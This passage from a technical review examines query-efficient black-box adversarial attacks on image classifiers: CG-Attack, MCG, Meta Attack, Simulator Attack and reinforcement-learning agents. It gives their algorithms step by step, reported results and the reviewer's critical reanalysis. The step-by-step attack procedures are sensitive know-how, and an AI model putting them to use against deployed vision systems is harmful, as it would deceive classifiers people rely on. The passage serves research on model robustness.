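Training the flow by maximum likelihood, as in AdvFlow, would require many adversarial perturbations, which take a long time to generate. Feng and colleagues instead define the distribution they want directly from the loss:

$$P_E(\delta \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, e^{-\lambda \mathcal{L}(\delta,\, x)} \quad \text{for } \delta \text{ within the budget,}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the margin loss with a floor, averaged over three surrogates, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. With $\lambda = 20$, the value for CIFAR-10, a perturbation whose loss is lower by 0.1 has $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the density. All perturbations that reach the floor are equally probable, so a flow that kept producing the same one would fit badly.

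Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $P_E$ to the flow's distribution $P_\theta$, where $\theta = (\phi, \mu, \sigma)$. The divergence is an average over $P_E$, which is hard to sample from, but its gradient can be written as an average over the flow's own samples. Up to a scale factor for each image, it is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{z_0}\!\left[ \frac{e^{-\lambda \mathcal{L}(\delta, x)}}{P_\theta(\delta \mid x)}\; \big(\nabla_\theta\, \delta\big)^{\!\top}\, \nabla_\delta \big( -\lambda \mathcal{L}(\delta, x) - \log P_\theta(\delta \mid x) \big) \right].$$

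The attacker draws 32 codes, decodes them and runs the perturbed images through the surrogates. A training step then moves each perturbation towards a lower loss and towards regions where the flow puts little probability, which keeps the samples from bunching together. The fraction in front gives more weight to perturbations that have a low loss but are rare under the flow. These steps require no queries to the target model.

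### What carries over to the target model

The trained flow describes perturbations that fool the surrogates, but the target may have a different architecture and training data. Transferring the whole distribution could therefore favour perturbations that don't work on the target. Feng and colleagues call these differences surrogate biases. They assume that the distributions for two classifiers differ mainly in $\mu$ and $\sigma$ and have nearly the same $\phi$, so the attack keeps $\phi$ fixed and re-estimates $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for every image. For a CIFAR-10 image, this means estimating 6,144 numbers, two for each entry of the code.

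To test the assumption, Feng and colleagues trained a flow on each target classifier and compared it with one trained on the other three. The symmetric divergence ranged from 48 to 91. When they added noise of up to 1% of each layer's largest weight, the divergence rose to between 225 and 387. The flows thus produce similar distributions, at least for convolutional networks trained on the same images.

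The search uses CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that adapts the spread of its samples as well as their mean:

1. Start with the surrogates' mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Draw 20 codes, decode them into perturbations and query the target with each.
3. Stop if one succeeds. Otherwise rank the codes by loss and keep the best ten.
4. Set the new mean to a weighted average of these ten, with more weight on the better codes.
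5. Widen the spread if successive moves of the mean point the same way, narrow it if they cancel out, and return to step 2.

The reported medians, such as 1, 21 and 421, are one more than a multiple of 20, so the attack evidently tries a single perturbation before the first full round. Replacing CMA-ES with NES made little difference. In untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the attack averaged 58 to 85 queries with NES and 30 to 82 with CMA-ES, and NES succeeded on slightly fewer images against three of the four models.

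### Reported query counts

Feng and colleagues attacked four convolutional networks on each data set and used the other three as surrogates each time. The perturbation budget was 0.03125 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet, and the limit was 10,000 queries. The table gives the range over the four target models, with averages over successful attacks only:

| Task | CG-Attack: success | Mean | Median | SignHunter: success | Mean | Median |
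|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 99.9–100% | 30–82 | 1 | 93.3–100% | 135–244 | 47–119 |
| CIFAR-10, to "airplane" | 98.8–100% | 651–861 | 421–621 | 99.7–100% | 827–1,432 | 657–1,121 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 97.3–100% | 77–210 | 1–21 | 100% | 219–316 | 48–124 |
| ImageNet, to "tow truck" | 90.9–93.2% | 3,532–4,293 | 2,861–4,061 | 93.1–94.0% | 3,951–4,460 | 3,372–4,036 |

CG-Attack's lead is large for untargeted attacks but shrinks as the task gets harder. For the two ImageNet target classes tested, "tow truck" and "saxophone", it needed 1% to 14% fewer queries than SignHunter on average but succeeded on fewer images in seven of the eight comparisons. The averages exclude failed attacks, so even this small lead may be overstated.

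The median of 1 query on CIFAR-10 is evidence of how well the perturbations transfer from the surrogates to the target. In a separate test, Feng and colleagues drew one perturbation per image from the surrogates' flow and submitted it without any search. These perturbations fooled ResNet on 74.9% of images, DenseNet on 84.1%, VGG on 84.5% and PyramidNet on 92.1%. The ImageNet median of 21 is also weak evidence about the search, because the first 21 perturbations come from the distribution learned on the surrogates, before the target's responses have changed it.

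These figures also let us estimate how many queries the search takes when the first query fails (the calculation is original to this report). If the first query succeeded as often in the main experiment, the remaining images took about 270 to 370 queries each on average. For every model, that is more than SignHunter's average over all images. The remaining images are probably harder than most, which makes the comparison unfair to CG-Attack, but it shows no sign of an unusually efficient search.

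### The test of partial transfer

If surrogate bias is a real problem, an attack that transfers everything should do worse than one that re-estimates $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Feng and colleagues varied how much of the flow the queries re-estimate, again for untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10:

| Re-estimated for each image | Success | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.9–92.1% | – | – |
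| $\mu$ and $\sigma$ | 99.9–100% | 30–82 | 1 |
| $\mu$, $\sigma$ and the first layer | 97.2–99.5% | 108–134 | 41–81 |
| $\mu$, $\sigma$ and all layers | 82.4–87.5% | 386–528 | 221–421 |

The first row repeats the success rates of the single draw, so the version in that row had one query per image, while the others had up to 10,000. The row shows that one query is often too few, which would be true with or without bias. A fairer version would keep drawing new perturbations from the surrogates' distribution up to the same limit, but Feng and colleagues do not report one.

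The lower rows are better evidence for a different claim, that re-estimating the mapping along with $\mu$ and $\sigma$ makes the attack slower and less successful. Part of the reason may be that the re-estimated layers did not start from the surrogates' weights. If they had, the first perturbation would still have fooled the target on most images, and the median query count would have stayed at 1. The table therefore supports transferring the mapping, but it does not show how much bias the new $\mu$ and $\sigma$ correct.

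### When surrogates and targets differ more

Feng and colleagues argue that partial transfer makes CG-Attack robust to differences in training data. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with the same split training sets as for TREMBA. The table gives average queries, with SignHunter's in brackets:

| Target model | Same training data | Different images | Different classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 82 (135) | 123 (141) | 104 (138) |
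| DenseNet | 43 (214) | 89 (156) | 132 (150) |
| VGG | 56 (244) | 128 (168) | 137 (166) |
| PyramidNet | 30 (162) | 61 (182) | 110 (144) |

The success rate held up well and never fell below 98.2%. But the average number of queries rose by 27% to 264%, whereas TREMBA's had roughly doubled at most. With no class in common, CG-Attack kept only a small lead over SignHunter. Its large lead in the main experiment thus came mostly from surrogates that had learned from the target's own training images. On ImageNet, with separate classes, CG-Attack averaged 165 to 246 queries and SignHunter 164 to 294. (The figures for TREMBA and Meta Attack in that ImageNet test repeat the CIFAR-10 ones digit for digit, apparently by mistake.)

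The attack also benefits from several surrogates. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning*, reran it with a single ResNet as the surrogate. The two papers share several authors, so this is not an independent check. On four CIFAR-10 models of the same families, the attack now averaged 94 to 386 queries, and SignHunter needed fewer on three of them. For targeted attacks on ImageNet, CG-Attack averaged 2,260 to 2,977 queries with success rates of 78% to 97%, while SignHunter averaged 1,116 to 1,836 queries with success rates of at least 99.4%.

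CG-Attack did much worse when it had only one surrogate and that surrogate was trained on different classes from the target. When Yin and colleagues trained the surrogate on five ImageNet classes and the targets on five others, CG-Attack succeeded on only 36% to 64% of images, while SignHunter stayed above 98%. Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of at least 97% for a similar split with three surrogates. The number of surrogates probably explains part of the difference, though the two studies also used different classes.

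The surrogate and target may also differ in whether they were adversarially trained. With ordinary surrogates, CG-Attack succeeded on 58.5% of images against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, using an average of 790 queries. SignHunter had about the same success rate but needed a quarter more queries. With an adversarially trained surrogate, CG-Attack's success rate rose to 64.3%. On ImageNet, the same change raised it from 63.3% to 72.1%. An attacker who guesses the defence correctly therefore gains six to nine percentage points. The CIFAR-10 model was probably less robust than most adversarially trained models, since even AutoAttack had a lower success rate against a well-known model with the same defence.

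### Adding meta-learning

CG-Attack starts the attack on each image from the same trained flow and does not use the target model's outputs on earlier images. Yin and colleagues designed the Meta Conditional Generator (MCG) to reuse those outputs. MCG treats the attack on each image as a separate task and applies meta-learning, so that a few training steps should adapt the generator to a new image.

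The generator is again a conditional flow. The attacker first fits it to perturbations that PGD has found on a surrogate. Meta-training then lowers the surrogate's margin loss on many images, with four gradient steps on each image before the shared weights move towards the result. The target model plays no part until the attack, which adapts two networks:

- *For the target*, the attacker retrains the last three layers of the surrogate to reproduce the target's outputs on images already attacked, both clean and perturbed, and on the new clean image. The surrogate comes to resemble the target more as the attacker works through a set of images.
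- *For the image*, the attacker takes a few more gradient steps on the generator, using the updated surrogate. This needs no queries.

The generator then supplies a starting perturbation, or a starting distribution, for an existing attack such as NES, SignHunter or CG-Attack. The generator worked best with Square Attack, a random search that changes square patches of the image and requires no training. On CIFAR-10, MCG reduced Square Attack's average number of queries from 166–342 to 30–58 for untargeted attacks and from 400–827 to 55–142 for targeted attacks. The reduction was much smaller for targeted attacks on ImageNet, at 19% to 32%.

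### What each adaptation adds

Several of the paper's experiments together show how much each stage contributes. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet images on which the first query succeeded, for untargeted attacks with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 0.05:

| Target model | Flow fitted to PGD perturbations | With meta-training | With tuning to the image | With tuning to the target as well |
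|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 35.2 | 56.8 | 57.9 | 60.1 |
| VGG16 | 46.1 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
| Wide-ResNet-50 | – | 49.5 | 50.1 | 51.3 |
| Inception v3 | – | 26.4 | 26.4 | 30.0 |

Offline training accounts for nearly all of the gain. Tuning the generator to each image added at most 1.1 points. Tuning the surrogate to the target added 0.9 to 3.6 points and reduced the average number of queries by 10% on ResNet-18 and 17% on VGG16.

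Meta-learning itself is a doubtful explanation for the large jump in the second column. The flow in the first column was trained only to imitate PGD's perturbations, without using the surrogate's loss. Meta-training changed both the loss and the update rule, and Yin and colleagues do not report a generator trained on the same loss in the ordinary way, as TREMBA's is. Meta-learning is supposed to make a model adapt quickly, yet adaptation to the image hardly helped. The change of loss may well explain most of the jump.

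On some models, a good transfer attack can fool as many images as MCG does with its first query. MI, which adds momentum to PGD's steps and uses no generator, fooled 56.1% of images on ResNet-18, 62.0% on VGG16, 66.8% on Wide-ResNet-50 and 26.4% on Inception v3. When Yin and colleagues fitted the flow to MI's perturbations instead of PGD's, MCG outperformed MI on all four models, but only slightly on Wide-ResNet-50.

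The experiments also separate the generator's value as a starting point from its value as a search space. Combined with CG-Attack, MCG continues the search in the flow's codes. Combined with Square Attack, it supplies one perturbation and the rest of the search runs on pixels. Square Attack needed fewer queries in all sixteen comparisons, by a factor of 1.6 to 6.7. TREMBA's results had pointed the other way, with the learned space apparently mattering more than the start. The contrast suggests that a flow with as many code entries as the perturbation has numbers is a poor space to search, even if its first samples are good. (The factors rest on the main results. For untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues give 74 to 263 queries for MCG with CG-Attack in one comparison and 13 to 42 in another, without explaining the difference.)

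MCG depends on a suitable surrogate too. It cut Square Attack's queries by 41% to 70% on ordinary ImageNet models, but by only 10% to 24% when the surrogate and targets were trained on separate ImageNet classes, and the median rose to between 97 and 271 queries. On two adversarially trained ResNet-50 models, it cut queries by 8% and 17% and did not change the success rate.

All these results are on convolutional networks from before 2020. In 2026, *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* tested CG-Attack and MCG as baselines for its own attack, with a limit of 100 queries, on ResNet-50 and five more recent models, including two vision transformers. CG-Attack succeeded on 44% of images against ResNet-50, but on only 13% to 22% against the newer models. MCG succeeded on 83% against ResNet-50 and 21% to 49% against the newer models. On a current data-centre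 graphics card, CG-Attack took about 4.3 hours of training and 12 minutes per image, while MCG took 19 hours of training and 17.5 minutes per image. AdvFlow took 11 minutes of training and about two minutes per image.

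## Meta Attack and Simulator Attack: predicting an unseen model's gradients and scores

MCG uses meta-learning mainly to find a good starting perturbation. Two older attacks use it to replace some queries with a network's predictions. Meta Attack, which Du and colleagues posted in 2019, trains a network to predict the gradient of the target model's loss, and Simulator Attack, from 2020, trains one to predict the target's scores. In both, the attacker keeps adjusting the network to the target throughout the attack. Both used fewer queries than most of the older attacks in the same tests, but an untrained network adjusted in the same way achieved much of this reduction.

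### Training a network to predict gradients

The attacker starts with several classifiers whose weights are known. For each training image and each classifier, one backward pass gives the gradient $g_i(x)$ of the margin loss with respect to the pixels. A small convolutional network $A_\theta$, shaped like an autoencoder, then learns to output this gradient map when it receives the image:

$$\mathcal{L}_i(\theta) = \big\| A_\theta(x) - g_i(x) \big\|_2^2 .$$

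Different classifiers have different gradients at the same image, so no single map is right for all of them. A network trained in the ordinary way on the pooled pairs would tend towards the average map. Du and colleagues instead wanted weights that are a good starting point for learning any one classifier's gradients from a few examples. They treated each classifier as a separate task and used Reptile, a meta-learning method by Nichol, Achiam and Schulman. Each round has two parts:

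1. For every classifier $i$, copy the weights $\theta$ and train the copy briefly on a small sample of that classifier's pairs, which gives $\theta'_i$.
2. Move the shared weights part of the way towards the average of the copies, $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon\, \frac{1}{n} \sum_i (\theta'_i - \theta)$.

If the brief training is a single gradient step of size $\alpha$, then $\theta'_i - \theta = -\alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}_i$, and Reptile is just ordinary gradient descent on the average loss. It differs only with two or more steps. Suppose that the copy trains first on batch $a$ and then on batch $b$ from the same classifier, with gradients $g_a$ and $g_b$ at the original weights. The first step changes the second gradient to about $g_b - \alpha H_b\, g_a$, where $H_b$ is the matrix of second derivatives for batch $b$. The copy therefore moves by

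$$-\alpha (g_a + g_b) + \alpha^2 H_b\, g_a .$$

Averaged over the order of the batches, $H_b\, g_a$ is half the gradient of the inner product $g_a \cdot g_b$. The extra term therefore moves the weights toward values where the two gradients agree more, so a step that fits one batch also helps with the other. This is why a network trained with Reptile can adapt from few examples. Du and colleagues' description allows one or several steps, but their pseudocode has only one, so it is unclear how much their training differed from ordinary training.

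### What each measurement costs

During the attack, the network predicts most gradients for free, and the attacker measures a few of their entries at intervals. With $q$ for the number of colour values measured and $m$ for the interval, the attack runs as follows:

1. At most steps, feed the current image to the network, pick the $q$ colour values with the largest predicted gradients and change only those.
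2. At every $m$-th step, take the $q$ largest entries of the previous map and measure the true gradient there by finite differences. Train the network briefly to match the measured values, then use them to change the image.
3. After each step, submit the image once to see whether it fools the target.

On CIFAR-10, $q$ was 500 and $m$ was 5. Each measurement takes two queries per colour value, or 1,000 in total, compared with 6,144 for a full gradient. A five-step cycle includes one measurement and therefore uses 1,005 queries.

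The average untargeted attack on CIFAR-10 took 1,583 queries, enough for one or two measurements and about eight steps. If Du and colleagues counted every query this way, an attack could end within the first four queries or after 1,005 to 1,009, but not in between. An attacker limited to 1,000 queries per image would get only the four predictions before the first measurement.

On tiny-ImageNet, whose photographs are 64 by 64 pixels, Meta Attack measured the gradient for 500 of the 12,288 colour values every third step. On MNIST, it measured the gradient for 128 of the 784 pixel values every fifth step, using 256 queries each time.

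### Fewer queries, and sometimes fewer successes

The CIFAR-10 network learned from three classifiers, VGG13, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, and then attacked a ResNet-18. On tiny-ImageNet, the two targets were larger versions of networks used in training. All of these classifiers date from 2014 or 2015. The table gives average queries, with success rates in brackets. In the last column, the network learned from CIFAR-10 to attack tiny-ImageNet classifiers, or the other way round:

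| Task | Target model | ZOO | AutoZOOM | Meta Attack | Meta Attack, other data set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8,192 (100%) | 3,112 (100%) | 1,583 (94%) | 1,765 (92%) |
| Untargeted | tiny-ImageNet, VGG19 | 27,827 (100%) | 8,904 (100%) | 3,278 (99%) | 3,624 (99%) |
| Untargeted | tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 25,344 (100%) | 9,770 (100%) | 3,268 (99%) | 3,540 (99%) |
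| Targeted | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 66,400 (100%) | 9,082 (100%) | 3,667 (93%) | 3,899 (92%) |
| Targeted | tiny-ImageNet, VGG19 | 119,648 (74%) | 53,778 (87%) | 11,498 (54%) | 12,275 (55%) |
| Targeted | tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 88,966 (60%) | 52,174 (95%) | 12,897 (54%) | 13,435 (69%) |

For untargeted attacks, Meta Attack took a third to a half as many queries as AutoZOOM and succeeded on nearly as many images. For targeted attacks on tiny-ImageNet, it used about a quarter of AutoZOOM's queries, but the comparison is harder to interpret because Meta Attack failed on 46% of images, whereas AutoZOOM failed on 13% with VGG19 and 5% with ResNet-34. If the query averages leave out failures, as is usual, Meta Attack's average covers only the easier half of the images.

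The perturbations also differ in size, because the attacks had no common size limit. In the targeted CIFAR-10 test, Meta Attack's perturbations averaged 0.77 in Euclidean length and AutoZOOM's averaged 0.51. Larger changes make it easier to fool a classifier, so part of the saving there may come from accepting more visible perturbations.

Training on the other data set raised the average number of queries by only 4% to 12%. In targeted attacks on the tiny-ImageNet ResNet-34, the network trained on CIFAR-10 had a success rate 15 percentage points higher than the one trained on tiny-ImageNet. Du and colleagues take these results as evidence that the network generalises well, but we would also expect them if the training contributed little.

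### How accurate the predicted gradients are

Du and colleagues compared the predictions with the true gradients of the tiny-ImageNet ResNet-34. The average cosine was 0.356 for untargeted attacks and 0.225 for targeted ones. ZOO's estimates reached 0.395 and 0.363, at seven to eight times as many queries per attack. (A finite-difference gradient over all colour values would have a cosine close to 1, so ZOO's figures probably describe the partial gradients from its small batches.)

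A cosine of 0.356 is high for the number of queries Meta Attack used. By the formula in the first section, random directions in 12,288 dimensions would need about 3,600 queries to estimate a single gradient that well, which is more than Meta Attack used for an average complete attack. For a cosine of 0.225, they would need about 1,300 queries, compared with Meta Attack's average of about 330 per step. A search with a smoothness prior would need fewer queries than random directions in both cases.

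The cosine is probably lower for targeted attacks because the network was trained on gradients of the untargeted loss, which lowers the lead of the true class. Its only input is the image, so it receives no information about the attacker's target class except through the colour values measured during the attack.

### What meta-training contributes

To measure the benefit of meta-training, Du and colleagues also ran the attack with a randomly initialised network, which learned only from the measurements made during the attack. Across the three data sets, the meta-trained network used on average 30% fewer queries and had a 7% higher success rate. An appendix gives more detail for MNIST:

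| Network at the start of the attack | Untargeted: success | Queries | Targeted: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-trained on known classifiers | 100% | 1,103 | 100% | 1,971 |
| Meta-trained on gradients estimated with queries | 100% | 1,130 | 100% | 2,105 |
| Trained normally on one classifier | 100% | 1,899 | 100% | 2,905 |
| Untrained | 91.2% | 1,721 | 89.5% | 3,040 |

The appendix labels the first row as the reported results, but its numbers don't match the main results, which are about a third lower, at 749 queries for untargeted attacks and 1,299 for targeted ones. Du and colleagues do not explain the difference. The appendix figures are better for judging meta-training because they appear alongside the results for the other networks.

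In the same paper, ZOO needed 21,760 queries for untargeted attacks on MNIST. The untrained network needed about 20,000 fewer, and meta-training cut another 618, so about 97% of the total reduction came without any offline learning. This comparison favors the untrained network, because ZOO uses a very large number of queries and the untrained network failed on 9% of images. AutoZOOM, which needed 2,412 queries, is a stricter baseline. Measured against it, the untrained network accounts for slightly more than half of the reduction.

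Even an untrained network can help because, as Du and colleagues point out, the adjustments during the attack work like the brief training in Reptile, so the network catches up after enough of them. The architecture probably helps too. A convolutional network uses the same weights at every position, so fitting 128 measured values also changes its predictions for the other 656. On MNIST, the difference between 1,721 and 1,103 queries corresponds to about two measurements, which is roughly how long the untrained network takes to catch up.

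The third row of the table leaves open whether the meta-trained network's advantage comes from Reptile or from the variety of classifiers it learned from. Normal training did no better than no training in the untargeted test, but the normally trained network had learned from one classifier, while the meta-trained network had learned from several. The comparison lacks a network trained normally on all the classifiers, which would help separate the two explanations.

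The second row matters for an attacker who has no classifiers to train on. Du and colleagues used ZOO to estimate the training gradients from four black-box models, and the attack worked almost as well. But measuring every pixel for 10,000 training images on four models would take about 63 million queries.

### Simulator Attack: a substitute that answers queries

Ma, Chen and Yong (2020), in *Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks*, saw two weaknesses in Meta Attack. Its network learns only from clean images but has to predict gradients at perturbed ones during an attack. It also has to predict a whole gradient map, which is difficult for a small network and gets harder with larger images. Their own network, the Simulator, predicts only the classifier's scores and learns from examples taken from actual attacks.

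The attack it builds on is Bandits, which keeps a running guess of the gradient and improves it with one pair of queries per iteration. Ma and colleagues ran Bandits against 14 classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 16 for tiny-ImageNet, and recorded the first 100 query pairs of each attack together with the logits. Each recorded attack is one task for meta-learning. Starting from the shared weights $\theta$, the Simulator takes 12 training steps on the first 50 pairs, with the squared difference between its logits and the recorded ones as the loss. This gives adapted weights $\theta'_k$ for task $k$. The shared weights then move so as to reduce the adapted network's error on the last 50 pairs:

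$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \lambda\, \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_\theta\, \mathcal{L}\big(\theta'_k;\ \text{pairs 51 to 100 of task } k\big).$$

The gradient passes back through all 12 training steps. Reptile uses neither a second set of examples nor a gradient through the adaptation. The Simulator's training closely matches the attack, since in both the network learns from early queries and must predict the answers to later ones. Training a Simulator on 30,000 recorded attacks took 72 hours on one data-centre graphics card of the time.

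The attack follows Bandits, except that the target model answers only some of the pairs:

1. For the first ten iterations, submit both images of each pair to the target and record its answers.
2. From then on, submit only every fifth pair to the target, and use the ten most recent pairs to train the Simulator a little further.
3. Submit all other pairs to the Simulator and treat its answers as if they came from the target.

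After the first 20 queries, the attack sends only every fifth pair of queries to the target, and the Simulator predicts the target's outputs for the other 80%. A shorter interval uses more queries to the target but keeps the Simulator closer to it. For targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, sending every third pair instead of every fifth raised the success rate by one to two percentage points.

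### Results against Meta Attack and Bandits

Ma and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries per image. The table gives the ranges over four CIFAR-10 targets and three tiny-ImageNet targets, all of them convolutional networks from before 2020, with a perturbation budget of 8/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, untargeted: success | Queries | CIFAR-10, targeted: success | Queries | tiny-ImageNet, untargeted: success | Queries |
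|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 71–87% | 628–1,559 | 64–90% | 3,046–4,355 | 45–74% | 1,306–2,104 |
| P-RGF | 97–98% | 337–742 | – | – | 84–95% | 883–1,583 |
| Meta Attack | 91–99% | 1,987–3,456 | 59–96% | 3,461–4,960 | 34–71% | 3,789–4,101 |
| Bandits | 99–100% | 391–1,015 | 77–98% | 1,755–2,830 | 94–99% | 964–1,737 |
| Simulator Attack | 97–100% | 248–779 | 79–97% | 1,470–2,474 | 97–99% | 811–1,445 |

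In the untargeted CIFAR-10 tests, Simulator Attack used between an eighth and a quarter of Meta Attack's queries. Meta Attack needed more queries than Bandits in every column. Du and colleagues had found the reverse, with Bandits averaging 4,491 queries and Meta Attack 1,583 on their CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. The perturbations in their tests were much smaller, which may suit Meta Attack because it changes only the most important colour values.

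The comparison is probably unfair to Meta Attack. Ma and colleagues had it measure only 125 colour values at a time, while Du and colleagues used 500. They had tested settings from 350 to 600 on CIFAR-10 and found that lower ones saved queries but reduced the success rate. On tiny-ImageNet, 125 values are about 1% of the image, which may be one reason Meta Attack failed on most images for two of the three targets.

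The gain over Bandits is a safer measure because Simulator Attack uses the same search with the same settings. With perturbations limited to 8/255, it used 23% to 37% fewer queries in the untargeted CIFAR-10 tests, but its success rate was up to three percentage points lower. On tiny-ImageNet it used 13% to 21% fewer queries and succeeded slightly more often. It did best in targeted attacks on tiny-ImageNet with a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length, where it used 28% to 30% fewer queries than Bandits and raised the success rates from 72–85% to 84–90%.

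These savings are far smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract claims a reduction of "several orders of magnitude" compared with the baseline, Bandits, but the body of the paper gives a factor of up to two. Even against Meta Attack, the largest ratio of average queries is 47, which is less than two orders of magnitude.

P-RGF, which uses the gradient of a single surrogate and no meta-learning, came close to Simulator Attack on several models. On PyramidNet-272, a very deep CIFAR-10 network, it averaged 742 queries, compared with 779 for Simulator Attack, and had a slightly higher success rate. On the other three CIFAR-10 models, Simulator Attack needed 26% to 34% fewer queries than P-RGF.

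### How good the simulated answers are

The query counts also allow an estimate of how useful the Simulator's outputs are (this report's own calculation). It uses untargeted CIFAR-10 attacks with a Euclidean limit of 4.6, which is loose, since changing every colour value by 8/255 gives a distance of only 1.74. On one of the Wide-ResNets, Bandits took a median of 80 queries, or 40 iterations. Simulator Attack took 34 queries, with ten pairs at the start and seven afterwards, so it ran for at least 45 iterations. The Simulator's outputs were thus nearly as useful as the target model's. On PyramidNet-272, the medians were 110 queries (55 iterations) for Bandits and 52 queries (at least 90 iterations) for Simulator Attack, so the Simulator's outputs seem to be much less useful in longer attacks.

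The attacker must also check whether the current image fools the target, and Ma and colleagues' algorithm includes no query for this. If each iteration took one extra query, the medians on PyramidNet-272 would be about 165 for Bandits and 142 for Simulator Attack, and the saving would shrink from 53% to 14%. An attacker could avoid most of these extra queries by checking only when sending a pair to the target anyway.

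As with Meta Attack, the most informative test replaces the trained network with an untrained one. On PyramidNet-272, again with the loose Euclidean limit, every version succeeded on all images:

| Attack | Average queries | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits, no Simulator | 151 | 110 | – |
| Untrained Simulator | 105 | 52 | 1,470 |
| Simulator trained without meta-learning | 102 | 52 | 1,374 |
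| Meta-trained Simulator | 92 | 52 | 834 |

The untrained network saves 46 queries on average, 78% of the 59 saved with meta-training, and has the same median. Meta-training helps mainly on the hardest images, where the attack queries the Simulator for longer. Ma and colleagues also found that the meta-trained network's scores were closest to the target's at most stages of the attack. They report the query comparison for only one model and an easy task, so meta-training could matter more for targeted attacks or tighter query budgets.

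The way Bandits works may explain why an untrained network does so well. Bandits updates the image at every iteration, whether or not the latest query results improved its gradient estimate. Because successive gradients are so similar, an old estimate stays useful for a while. With a Simulator, the attacker queries the target model at only one step in five. A version of Bandits that reuses its last estimate for the other four steps might save almost as many queries, but Ma and colleagues do not report this test.

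### Predictions for defended models

For attacks on defended models, Ma and colleagues retrained the Simulator without recordings from ResNets, because all the defended targets were ResNet-50s. The remaining classifiers had no special defence. Against adversarially trained models, with a budget of 8/255, the Simulator saved some queries but lost successes:

| Data | Meta Attack | Bandits | Simulator Attack |
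|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 18.4%, 1,894 queries | 34.8%, 1,941 | 32.3%, 1,529 |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.0%, 1,863 | 44.9%, 1,609 | 35.6%, 1,318 |
| tiny-ImageNet | 20.1%, 3,413 | 49.0%, 1,855 | 42.5%, 1,631 |

Simulator Attack succeeded on fewer images than Bandits on all three data sets, so its lower averages may partly come from leaving out harder images. Meta Attack had the lowest success rate of the three attacks in every test. A likely reason is that adversarially trained classifiers have gradients unlike those of the ordinary classifiers that both networks learned from.

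Simulator Attack did better against ComDefend, which cleans each image with a denoising network before classification. On CIFAR-10, Simulator Attack succeeded on 54.9% of images with 433 queries, while Bandits reached 44.7% with 786. Simulator Attack used the fewest queries of all the attacks against this defence, but NES had a higher success rate on all three data sets, by 5 to 27 percentage points. Ma and colleagues' description of Simulator Attack as the best therefore holds only for the number of queries.

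### Agents that learn from earlier attacks on the target

Both networks above learn from other classifiers before the attack, but an attacker can also learn from earlier attacks on the target itself. *Adversarial Agents* (Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) does this with reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns to prefer those that bring a reward. The attacker then uses the trained agent on new images without updating the agent.

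At each step, the agent receives the current image, its correct label and the target's scores. It picks five colour values and changes each by at most 0.05. The attacker shortens the total change if its Euclidean length exceeds 0.3, and submits the result. If the probability of the true class has fallen, the change stays, and the agent's reward is

$$r_t = \log F(x_t)_y - \log F(x_{t+1})_y .$$

Otherwise the attacker discards the change. This rule already makes the attack a simple random search, so even an untrained agent fools the target on some images. During training, the success rate rose by between 8.7% and 13.2%, depending on the target, and the average number of queries fell by up to 16.9%.

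Domico and colleagues trained the agent on half of each test set and evaluated it on the other half. Success rates on the new images were within four percentage points of those on the training images, so what the agent had learned was not specific to individual images. The table compares it on the new images with Square Attack, which learns nothing beforehand. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer:

| Data | Target model | Trained agent | Square Attack |
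|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 59%, 315 queries | 53%, 335 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 64%, 259 | 61%, 350 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/16 | 28%, 332 | 31%, 344 |
| SVHN | ResNet-50 | 45%, 285 | 48%, 263 |
| SVHN | VGG16 | 60%, 255 | 48%, 273 |
| SVHN | ViT-B/16 | 32%, 344 | 29%, 262 |

The agent did better on both measures for three of the six targets and worse on both for one. The paper's headline result is stronger, with 17 percentage points more successes and 31% fewer queries on the SVHN VGG16, but it comes from a second agent that has no fixed limit on perturbation size and is instead rewarded for keeping the perturbation small. Its perturbations averaged 0.42 in length, compared with 0.30 for Square Attack, so the two attacks' results are not directly comparable.

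The averages also exclude the queries used to train the agent, and Domico and colleagues do not report how many there were. For example, attacking each of the 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images once, at 300 queries each, would take 1.5 million queries. On the CIFAR-10 VGG16, the trained agent saves 91 queries per successful attack over Square Attack, so it would need about 16,500 successes to save as many queries as that training used. Domico and colleagues suggest training the agent on a surrogate instead, or adapting an agent trained on one target to another, but tested neither.

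It is less clear how new this approach is. RLAB, an earlier attack from *Robustness With Query Efficient Adversarial Attack Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023), also uses an agent that learns a policy. Domico and colleagues class RLAB as an attack that treats each image separately, but *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) lists it as one that trains an agent first. The 2026 paper's own attack trains a new agent for every image and keeps nothing for the next. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, it averaged 107 queries on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, while Square Attack averaged 147. Neither of these two attacks required training beforehand, and both averaged fewer queries than the 248 to 779 that Simulator Attack had needed on other CIFAR-10 models at the same budget.

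## Searching the latent spaces of GANs and diffusion models

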